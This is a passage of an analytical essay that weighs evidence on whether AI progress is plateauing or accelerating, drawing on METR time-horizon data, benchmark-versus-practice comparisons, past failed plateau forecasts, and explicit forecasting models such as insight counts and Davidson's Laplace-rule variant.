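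Reasoning training is also harder to apply widely than pretraining, which needed only text. It works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and those fields dominate the three accelerating measures. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, allowed five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that reinforcement learning had not targeted. This result gives some support to the idea that the method could run short of suitable uses, although the measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with reliable scores, and people have to build them unless skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks.

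### How long a task a model can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long people took to complete it. To estimate the time horizon, it gives a model a set of these tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against task length.

The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the first five results below. The last is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

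| Model | Released | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon doubled about every six months between GPT-4 and o1, and about every three and a half months between o1 and Claude Opus 4.6. It shows no sign of levelling off, but the last few figures are very imprecise because the models had solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be eight months, which is a slowdown. At 66 hours, it would be about six weeks.

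METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

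The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complains that a 50% success rate is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he also points out that the graph covers only software, and suggests that much of the recent gain came from tools such as code interpreters and automatic checkers rather than larger models. If so, the horizon reflects progress in both models and the programs around them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that a computer scores every task in the original set, that none involves working with others, and that mistakes rarely have consequences.

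*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more general objection. Capability has no unit that represents the same amount everywhere on the scale, as a degree Celsius does for temperature. Nobody knows whether going from 3 hours to 12 is as big an improvement as going from 30 seconds to 2 minutes, even though both look the same on METR's graph. Claims that progress is speeding up or slowing down therefore depend on the scale. This should make people cautious about the accelerations reported by METR and Epoch AI, which could even both result from how benchmarks work. The objection has less force against the claim that new models can do things older ones could not, because that claim requires only a ranking.

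### Benchmarks and real work

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam compares these graphs with data on how AI companies use their own models. He reports that on real tasks inside the companies, models succeed 80% of the time only when the task would take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI, or nine minutes at Google. Forecasters' estimates from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

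Some gap is expected because METR times people with general programming skill, and a specialist who already knows the code may be up to ten times as fast. But Naam's gap is several times larger than that, even after he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. He also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts implied.

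*Research acceleration*, from OpenAI, whose data he uses, provides the best reply. It estimates how often coding agents, which are models that write and run programs on their own, complete real research tasks. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The ratio of successes to failures roughly tripled for the shorter tasks and rose slightly more for the longer ones.

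Both sets of figures can be right. Naam's 80% threshold tests reliability, and a model that fails one short task in five will do badly on it however much it improves on long ones. Success also varies with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running finished models. Naam makes a strong case against treating a METR horizon of 16 hours as two days of an employee's work, but he does not show that improvement has stopped. OpenAI's figures are good evidence that it has continued, in real research as well as on benchmarks.

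### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

If models are becoming useful to researchers, they might change the rate of discovery. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this so far. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. Scores on AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%.

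Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to rely on the weaker part. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warned that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers easily checked tasks, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the years it used for comparison.

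METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. That counts against a suggestion by the researcher Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain Claude Mythos Preview's sudden jump in ability. But training compute is only one input. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

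Another, simpler explanation comes from the blogger nostalgebraist, who looked at each company's best models separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 acceleration that Epoch AI linked to reasoning models came from OpenAI, whose rate of progress roughly doubled. Anthropic's rate stayed the same in 2024 and doubled in late 2025, when Anthropic took the lead. Each company therefore sped up once, rather than the frontier doubling its pace twice to reach four times the original. Anthropic's doubling may just be the result of large-scale reasoning training arriving a year later.

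This fits the public scores well and explains two similar events with one cause. It also agrees with METR's view that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, could already reason step by step, so the theory depends on the scale of the training rather than when it began. METR also saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not. If nostalgebraist is right, the two accelerations came from one advance that a second company adopted later, and counting both would overstate the rate of discovery.

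More direct tests of AI's ability to invent have given modest results. In July 2026, The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* described an experiment in which METR had six models work on the NanoGPT speedrun. The models started from a highly refined version and could spend up to $10,000 on each attempt. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Human contributors needed about 16 hours for each 1%, at a cost of roughly $2,500. The contest's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

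Stronger models have appeared since then, but METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). AI seems to be helping researchers test and build faster, which should bring more derived advances, but so far there is little public evidence that it has found a new underlying method.

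### The results of 2026

General-purpose models have also produced a new cluster of successes outside machine learning. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, he says. Google's models have produced further proofs. Pachocki describes colleagues watching one model resolve questions they had long thought about, one after another, in a single chat thread.

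Pachocki says that transformative abilities in security emerged once losses fell below 0.8. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that recent advances in cryptography have led Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and several other companies to urge a rapid move to quantum-resistant encryption.

These successes are even more closely related than the ones that started the argument about deep learning. In the 2010s, engineers usually trained a separate network for each field, so each success required someone to make the method work again. A single model can now answer questions in many fields, so the correlation r in the formula for the effective number of observations is close to 1. A hundred theorems from one model therefore provide little more evidence about the rate of discovery than the first theorem alone.

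They matter much more for the question of how far existing methods can go. The pessimistic forecast assumes that applications are limited and that forecasters can see them running out. In 2023 very few people would have put the Riemann hypothesis on a list of remaining uses for the transformer. Any list meant to show that a method is nearly exhausted may therefore omit some of its most valuable uses.

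It is less clear that lower loss caused the mathematical results. Zvi asks how much of the connection comes from everything improving at the same time. The models that proved these theorems were also trained with more reinforcement learning than earlier ones, and reinforcement learning works best in subjects like mathematics.

### An avalanche of new methods

Pachocki thinks machine learning research could be next, and that a similar "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could conceivably come as soon as 2027. He reasons that mathematics changed suddenly once models were good enough, and that simple insights in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years. One example is the Chinchilla rebalancing of model size and training text, which required no new theory. In remarks that Zvi quotes, Boaz Barak of OpenAI describes the resulting loop, in which clever ideas lower the loss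 and models with a lower loss are better at producing clever ideas.

The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it seems, because a computer can check a finished proof without any experiment, whereas researchers have to test an idea for pretraining in training runs, and the most valuable ideas may show their advantage only in large ones. Pachocki accepts that his field relies more on experiments. Even if models proposed a thousand times as many ideas, laboratories would still have to choose which to test, and METR found models weak at the kind of judgement needed to choose a research direction.

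On the other hand, many ideas can be tested with little compute at several small sizes, and AI can run those tests around the clock. METR, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, saw no evidence at Anthropic of bottlenecks in compute, data or algorithms that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it said it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident. OpenAI's chief scientist also knows more about unreleased models than any outsider. An avalanche in 2027 therefore seems possible, but the case for it relies mainly on an analogy and private information.

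Even if progress speeds up, it might not come from the many discoveries some people expect. A thousand small improvements to the transformer would lower the loss quickly and still be derived advances. Capability has kept rising on nearly every measure, so deep learning has not already levelled off. But larger training runs, better data and the spread of reasoning training between companies could all produce that rise without a new underlying method. To show that such a method had arrived, a developer would need a technique that makes loss fall faster with compute than the transformer does, or that gives models abilities they do not gain from more training of the existing kinds.

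## How forecasts of a plateau or of more breakthroughs have fared

For most of deep learning's fourteen-year boom, people have predicted that it would run out of advances or that another technique would replace it, and enough time has passed to check some of these forecasts. Many forecasters claimed both that capability would stall and that the field would need new ideas. The first claim can be wrong even if the second is at least partly right.

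### Three months after the transformer

In "Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?", published in *MIT Technology Review* on 29 September 2017, the writer James Somers suggested that deep learning might have nearly run its course. Almost every recent advance depended on backpropagation, which Hinton and two colleagues had described in a 1986 paper. "Maybe we're not actually at the beginning of a revolution," Somers wrote. "Maybe we're at the end of one." Progress in AI might level off if researchers had already got nearly everything they could out of backpropagation.

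Somers's main reason was that neural networks understood so little. One program captioned a picture of a girl brushing her teeth as a boy holding a baseball bat. A network might need 40 million pictures to learn to recognise a hot dog, while a two-year-old needs one. He also thought recent progress was closer to tinkering than to science, and quoted Hinton's complaint that most conferences consisted of "making minor variations".

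Google researchers had published the transformer in June 2017. Within three years it had led to GPT-3, and developers still train their models with backpropagation. Somers was right that the advances shared this one old technique, but wrong to suspect that it was used up. He advised readers to look for the next big thing among ideas that did not really work yet, and his article included a sketch of Hinton's capsule networks. The transformer, by contrast, already worked as a better translation system, and readers at the time could easily have mistaken it for another minor variation.

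The complaint that machine learning needs far more data than a child does has held up better. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, but only after training on 300 billion tokens, far more language than any child hears.

In January 2019, MIT Technology Review's *We analyzed 16625 papers to figure out* concluded from 25 years of research papers that the era of deep learning was coming to an end. It called that era a small blip in the long attempt to replicate human intelligence. Earlier methods, such as expert systems, had lost their dominance, but that history did not show when the next change would come. Nearly eight years later, deep learning is still dominant.

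Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* collected a wider range of views in August 2019. Gary Marcus said the field had got ahead of itself and that continuing in the same direction would be destructive. He thought machines would never really understand a passage of fiction without common sense, and he wanted researchers to build it in, partly through symbolic reasoning. Pedro Domingos, a professor who also ran machine learning at the investment firm D.E. Shaw, expected two more decades of advances from deep learning alone. Frank Chen of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had guessed 40 years in a 2018 interview.

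Domingos's forecast runs until 2039 and Chen's until 2058, so only their early years can be checked. Both have been consistent with events so far. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, said the data supported continuing success but that nobody could tell how far it would go. He was right, but almost any outcome would have fit his statement.

Domingos also thought the field had become too focused on deep learning and was neglecting other ideas. So someone can expect decades of derived advances and still worry about the rate of discovery.

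### The limits listed in 2021

In *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021), AI100's panel wrote that "the recent dominance of deep learning may be coming to an end". The panel expected researchers to return to components that people design for particular problems, and thought the most progress over the next decade might come from neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic. One example of neurosymbolic AI was Dr. Fill, a crossword program that had just beaten every human contestant in an American tournament.

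The panel gave several reasons. Computer chips were no longer doubling in power every two years. Many problems had too little data. For example, surgeons had performed only a few hundred heart-lung transplants, too few to predict whether one would succeed. Changing one pixel could make a program mistake a bus for a banana. The panel also thought model size could not keep growing as it had, because OpenAI had calculated that the compute in the largest training runs was doubling every three and a half months.

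Compute growth did slow, as predicted. At the pace OpenAI had measured, compute would have grown about 145,000-fold in five years. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the largest runs of 2025 probably passed 10^26, an increase of roughly 300-fold. The mistake was to assume that deep learning needed the faster pace, because a 300-fold increase, together with better data and reasoning training, was enough to keep capability rising.

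*Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, also from 2021, similarly warned that the cost of improvement was becoming unsustainable. Costs rose enormously, but investors paid them. A forecaster who predicts a plateau from rising costs also has to predict how much investors will spend, and few foresaw how much they would spend.

About a week after the panel's forecast appeared, Hi-Network's *Mammoth AI report says era of deep learning may fade* called the predicted outcome unlikely.

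The neurosymbolic forecast has five years left and is harder to score. Companies did not go back to writing rules for each subject, and the panel's example of matching the design to the job, with transformers for language and convolutional networks for vision, was already going out of date. But language models now write and run programs, and some of the mathematical results of 2026 came with proofs that a computer had checked line by line. A proof-checking program is as symbolic as an expert system. On a generous reading, the combination the panel expected has arrived, in the form of neural networks that use symbolic programs as tools.

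### Marcus and the wall

Gary Marcus has made the longest series of warnings. His January 2018 paper listed ten concerns about deep learning and argued that reaching artificial general intelligence would require combining it with other techniques. His best-known warning is a March 2022 essay in *Nautilus*, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", which compared deep learning with earlier fashions in AI, including expert systems, whose results had only occasionally matched their promise.

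The essay's title was wrong as a forecast about capability. ChatGPT appeared eight months after the essay, and capability has since risen on nearly every measure. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026) states that capability "is not plateauing".

Marcus summarises his 2022 argument differently, as the claim that scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence and that the field would need new architectures. This claim has held up much better, partly because it is so hard to test. Developers never relied on scaling alone but also added reinforcement learning, intermediate reasoning steps and tools such as code interpreters, so nobody knows what a much larger GPT-3 without these could have done. Marcus was right that the field needed a new idea if reasoning models count as one, but if they are a derived advance, the old method went much further than he expected.

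Optimists have made bad forecasts too. According to Marcus's essay, Hinton advised hospitals in 2016 to stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Five years later, hospitals were still training them. Open Philanthropy's 2016 study of older forecasts dates the peak of AI hype to 1956–1973. It finds that few experts discussed human-level machines as a medium-term possibility afterwards, partly because they had learned from that period's failures. It adds that people often exaggerate how extreme the early predictions were.

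These older cases matter because every forecast made since 2017 has been tested against the same boom. If larger transformers had stopped improving in 2021, Somers, Marcus and the AI100 panel would all seem to have been right. Their errors are therefore strongly correlated, and by the formula for correlated observations, several failed predictions of a plateau provide little more evidence than one. The record is a good reason to distrust the particular arguments that failed, such as the argument that backpropagation is old, but a weaker reason to dismiss new predictions of a plateau.

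### Forecasts with a deadline

Few of these predictions gave a date, so forecasters could keep saying that the plateau was still to come. Nathan Benaich, an investor who has published the annual State of AI Report since 2018, uses it to make predictions for the following year and then grades them himself. Of 16 graded predictions about research, nine came true, two partly did and five failed. Across all subjects, the misses were more often about timing than direction. For example, a 2023 prediction that somebody would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model came true only after the year it covered.

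*The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) lists among the successes a prediction that transformers would achieve leading results beyond language. This was a good forecast of derived advances, and it needed only the assumption that a method that worked on one kind of sequence would work on others. Predicting a new underlying method is harder, because describing it in detail requires most of the work of inventing it.

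### The sceptics of 2025 and 2026

Some of the most recent sceptics helped build the current methods. Recent sceptics mostly accept that models will keep improving, but argue that they will not reach human-like intelligence unless someone finds something new.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025, Sutskever said the field was returning to an "age of research". He predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do. He was puzzled that models did so well on tests but much worse in practical use, and thought they generalised poorly compared with people.

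OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply about three months later, and its mathematical breakthroughs followed. This did not refute Sutskever, because nobody had trained a model at a hundred times the earlier scale. It may even support his emphasis on research, since OpenAI named research as one of the main reasons for the drop. But the work stayed within the existing approach, and the results were more dramatic than many people would have expected from listening to him.

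LeCun's position is stronger. Before leaving Meta in 2025, he said, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (quoted in Transformer). His alternative has had some early success. A robot using V-JEPA 2, a model built on his design, learned to move unfamiliar objects on command.

His best evidence is how little experience people need to learn to drive. Florida requires learners to log 50 hours of supervised driving before getting a licence, whereas Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions more in simulation. Somers made the same complaint about hot dogs, and nine years of progress have not fixed the problem. Whether this matters depends on the goal. A model that needs a thousand lifetimes of text to learn mathematics can still prove theorems, because developers have the text and need to train the model only once.

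In March 2026 Altman also bet that researchers can still find a new architecture "as big of a gain as transformers [were] to LSTMs", and suggested using AI to look for it. Marcus quotes him in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, reads the remark as a concession, and contrasts it with Altman's claim fourteen months earlier to know how to build artificial general intelligence. The quoted words don't support that reading very well, because Altman predicted a large improvement without saying that progress would stop if nobody found it.

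The bet would also be hard to settle because the transformer's gain over the LSTM depends on scale. A new design could match the roughly eightfold gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured in small models and still fall far short of the 352-fold gain they estimated for 2023. Altman also gave no deadline in the passage Marcus quotes. Pachocki's suggestion that an avalanche of such advances could come as soon as 2027 will be easier to check, although he said only that this was conceivable.

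The third AI100 report appeared on 10 November 2026. According to *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* (Smith, 2026), the report's panel credits scaling with the main advances in generative AI over the past five years, but says that scaling is running into limits on data and compute. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

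This forecast is milder than the one from 2021. The new panel, which shares at least one member with the old one, expects a change of direction within deep learning but does not predict the end of deep learning's dominance. Part of the forecast had already come true, as developers had been giving models more time to reason since 2024. The claim about scaling looks less secure, because OpenAI attributed its falling loss partly to investment in compute. The modest compute behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models better fits the panel's expectation of smarter algorithms.

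The panel was modest about its own forecasts, writing that few people had predicted where AI would be in 2026 and that, if the pace continued, the next five years should surprise people just as much.

### Who gains from the answer

Most of these forecasters have money or reputation at stake. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to pursue research whose details it keeps secret. Investors have less reason to back it or LeCun's AMI Labs if today's methods are enough. Altman needs investors to believe that progress will continue, and forecasting another great breakthrough helps persuade them. Domingos and Chen worked for investment firms, and Lee was an investor when he declared the age of discovery over. Marcus had a book criticising deep learning due out the month after Axios interviewed him.

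These interests don't fully offset each other. They also don't show that anyone was insincere, since people often start companies because of what they already believe. But a famous researcher's forecast is weaker evidence when the researcher is using it to raise money, especially if the supporting results are secret. The AI100 panels appeared to have less at stake, but their 2021 forecast was no better than the others.

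### Counting the insights still to come

Some forecasters have used explicit models instead of expert opinion. In 2018 the Median Group, a small research organisation, published a model based on major insights, meaning advances in understanding that improve AI without using more resources. The group listed past insights by date, fitted a straight line to their growth and used it to estimate how long it would take to find the rest. The estimate depends on the user's guess about what share has already been found.

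According to Epoch AI's review of forecasting models, the list includes discoveries judged at least as significant as the LSTM. *More Insight Timelines* notes that the list goes back to Han Dynasty China, although the straight line is based only on the years since 1945.

Suppose researchers have found n insights and find c more each year. If n is a fraction f of all the insights that artificial general intelligence requires, the remaining time is

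n(1/f − 1) / c

With 100 insights found, one more each year and half of the total complete, the wait is 100 years. If only a tenth is complete, it is 900 years. Nobody knows f, so the model can use a Pareto distribution, which gives substantial probability to very large totals. In a simple version, the chance that the total exceeds x is n/x. The chance of finding everything within t years is then

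ct / (n + ct)

If someone merges related insights evenly along the whole list, n and c shrink by the same factor and the forecast stays the same. The forecast changes if they merge only recent insights, for example by counting everything since 2012 as part of deep learning, because c then shrinks much more than n. The table assumes that half of the 100 insights date from the last 50 years.

| Treatment of the list | Insights found | New insights per year | Chance of finding the rest within 50 years |
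|---|---|---|---|
| No merging | 100 | 1 | 33% |
| Every five merged into one | 20 | 0.2 | 33% |
| Only the last 50 years merged, five into one | 60 | 0.2 | 14% |

People group insights very differently. In the forum thread *What were the biggest discoveries innovations in AI and ML*, one reply named only two innovations: the efficient calculation of derivatives, on which backpropagation depends, and the use of graphics chips. Others listed single systems, and one person suggested merging AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero into one entry.

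Using the Pareto distribution, Epoch AI reports a 4% chance of transformative or general AI by 2030, an 8% chance by 2050, and a median date after the year 3000. Its staff gave the model only 3% of the total weight when they combined five such models. New insights arrive at a constant rate in the model, so its distant date for general intelligence is not a forecast of a plateau.

By assuming a constant rate, the model leaves out both triggering, where one insight makes others easier to find, and fishing-out, where each insight uses up a limited stock. As Epoch AI points out, the rate could fall if researchers have already found the easy insights, or rise as research funding grows. A straight line through the running total of past insights is weak support for a constant rate, because a running total can only go up and each point includes all the earlier ones. The most recent insights are also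 the most likely to be missing from the list, because insights can take time to be recognized.

### Counting years of failure

Tom Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, avoids listing insights altogether. It treats each year of research as a trial that could have produced artificial general intelligence and did not. Davidson replaces Laplace's rule, with its 50% chance of success in the first year, by a general version:

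chance in the next year = 1 / (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the estimated chance of success in the first year, n is the number of years without success, and v, the number of "virtual successes", sets how much weight the forecaster gives the starting estimate. Epoch AI shows that if the starting estimate is 1/100, a hundred years without success lower it to 1/200 when v is 1, but only to 1/110 when v is 10.

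Davidson's central choice is N = 300 and v = 1, with trials beginning after the Dartmouth Conference of 1956. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for 2021 was 1/364, or about 0.3%. The chance over the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. Laplace's rule would give 20% for the same period.

Davidson repeated the calculation with other measures of effort.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
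|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| A 1% increase in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| A 1% increase in the largest training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

Combining these, with some weight on the possibility that nobody ever succeeds, gives about 8%. This estimate depends almost entirely on the first-year chance, which comes from comparisons with other ambitious projects. For example, Davidson lists 11 past science and engineering goals that took a median of 75 years to achieve. He calls all his arguments for the number fairly weak, and thinks others could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more.

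The trials are independent only if you know the true chance of success. Forecasters don't know it, so each failure lowers their estimate for the next year. Davidson admits that a constant chance is unrealistic, since researchers may have to complete several steps in order. He tested models with such steps and found that after a few decades they gave results within a factor of two of his original model's, because forecasters could not tell how many steps were left.

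The model gives no direct weight to the successes that started the argument about deep learning. It counts every year since 2012 as a failure, whatever advances occurred, because nobody built artificial general intelligence. The boom raises the forecast only by increasing the number of researchers and the amount of compute.

Forecasters can, however, apply the same rule to underlying methods. Suppose a forecaster in 2017 gave a one in ten chance that a method as important as the transformer would appear the following year. With v = 1, after nine years without such a method, the chance is 1/19 for the next year and 22% for the next five years. If the forecaster had started from one in thirty, the five-year chance would be 12%. But if reasoning models count as such a method, the nine years include a success, and the chances based on the one in ten estimate rise to 2/19 for the next year and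 40% for the next five.
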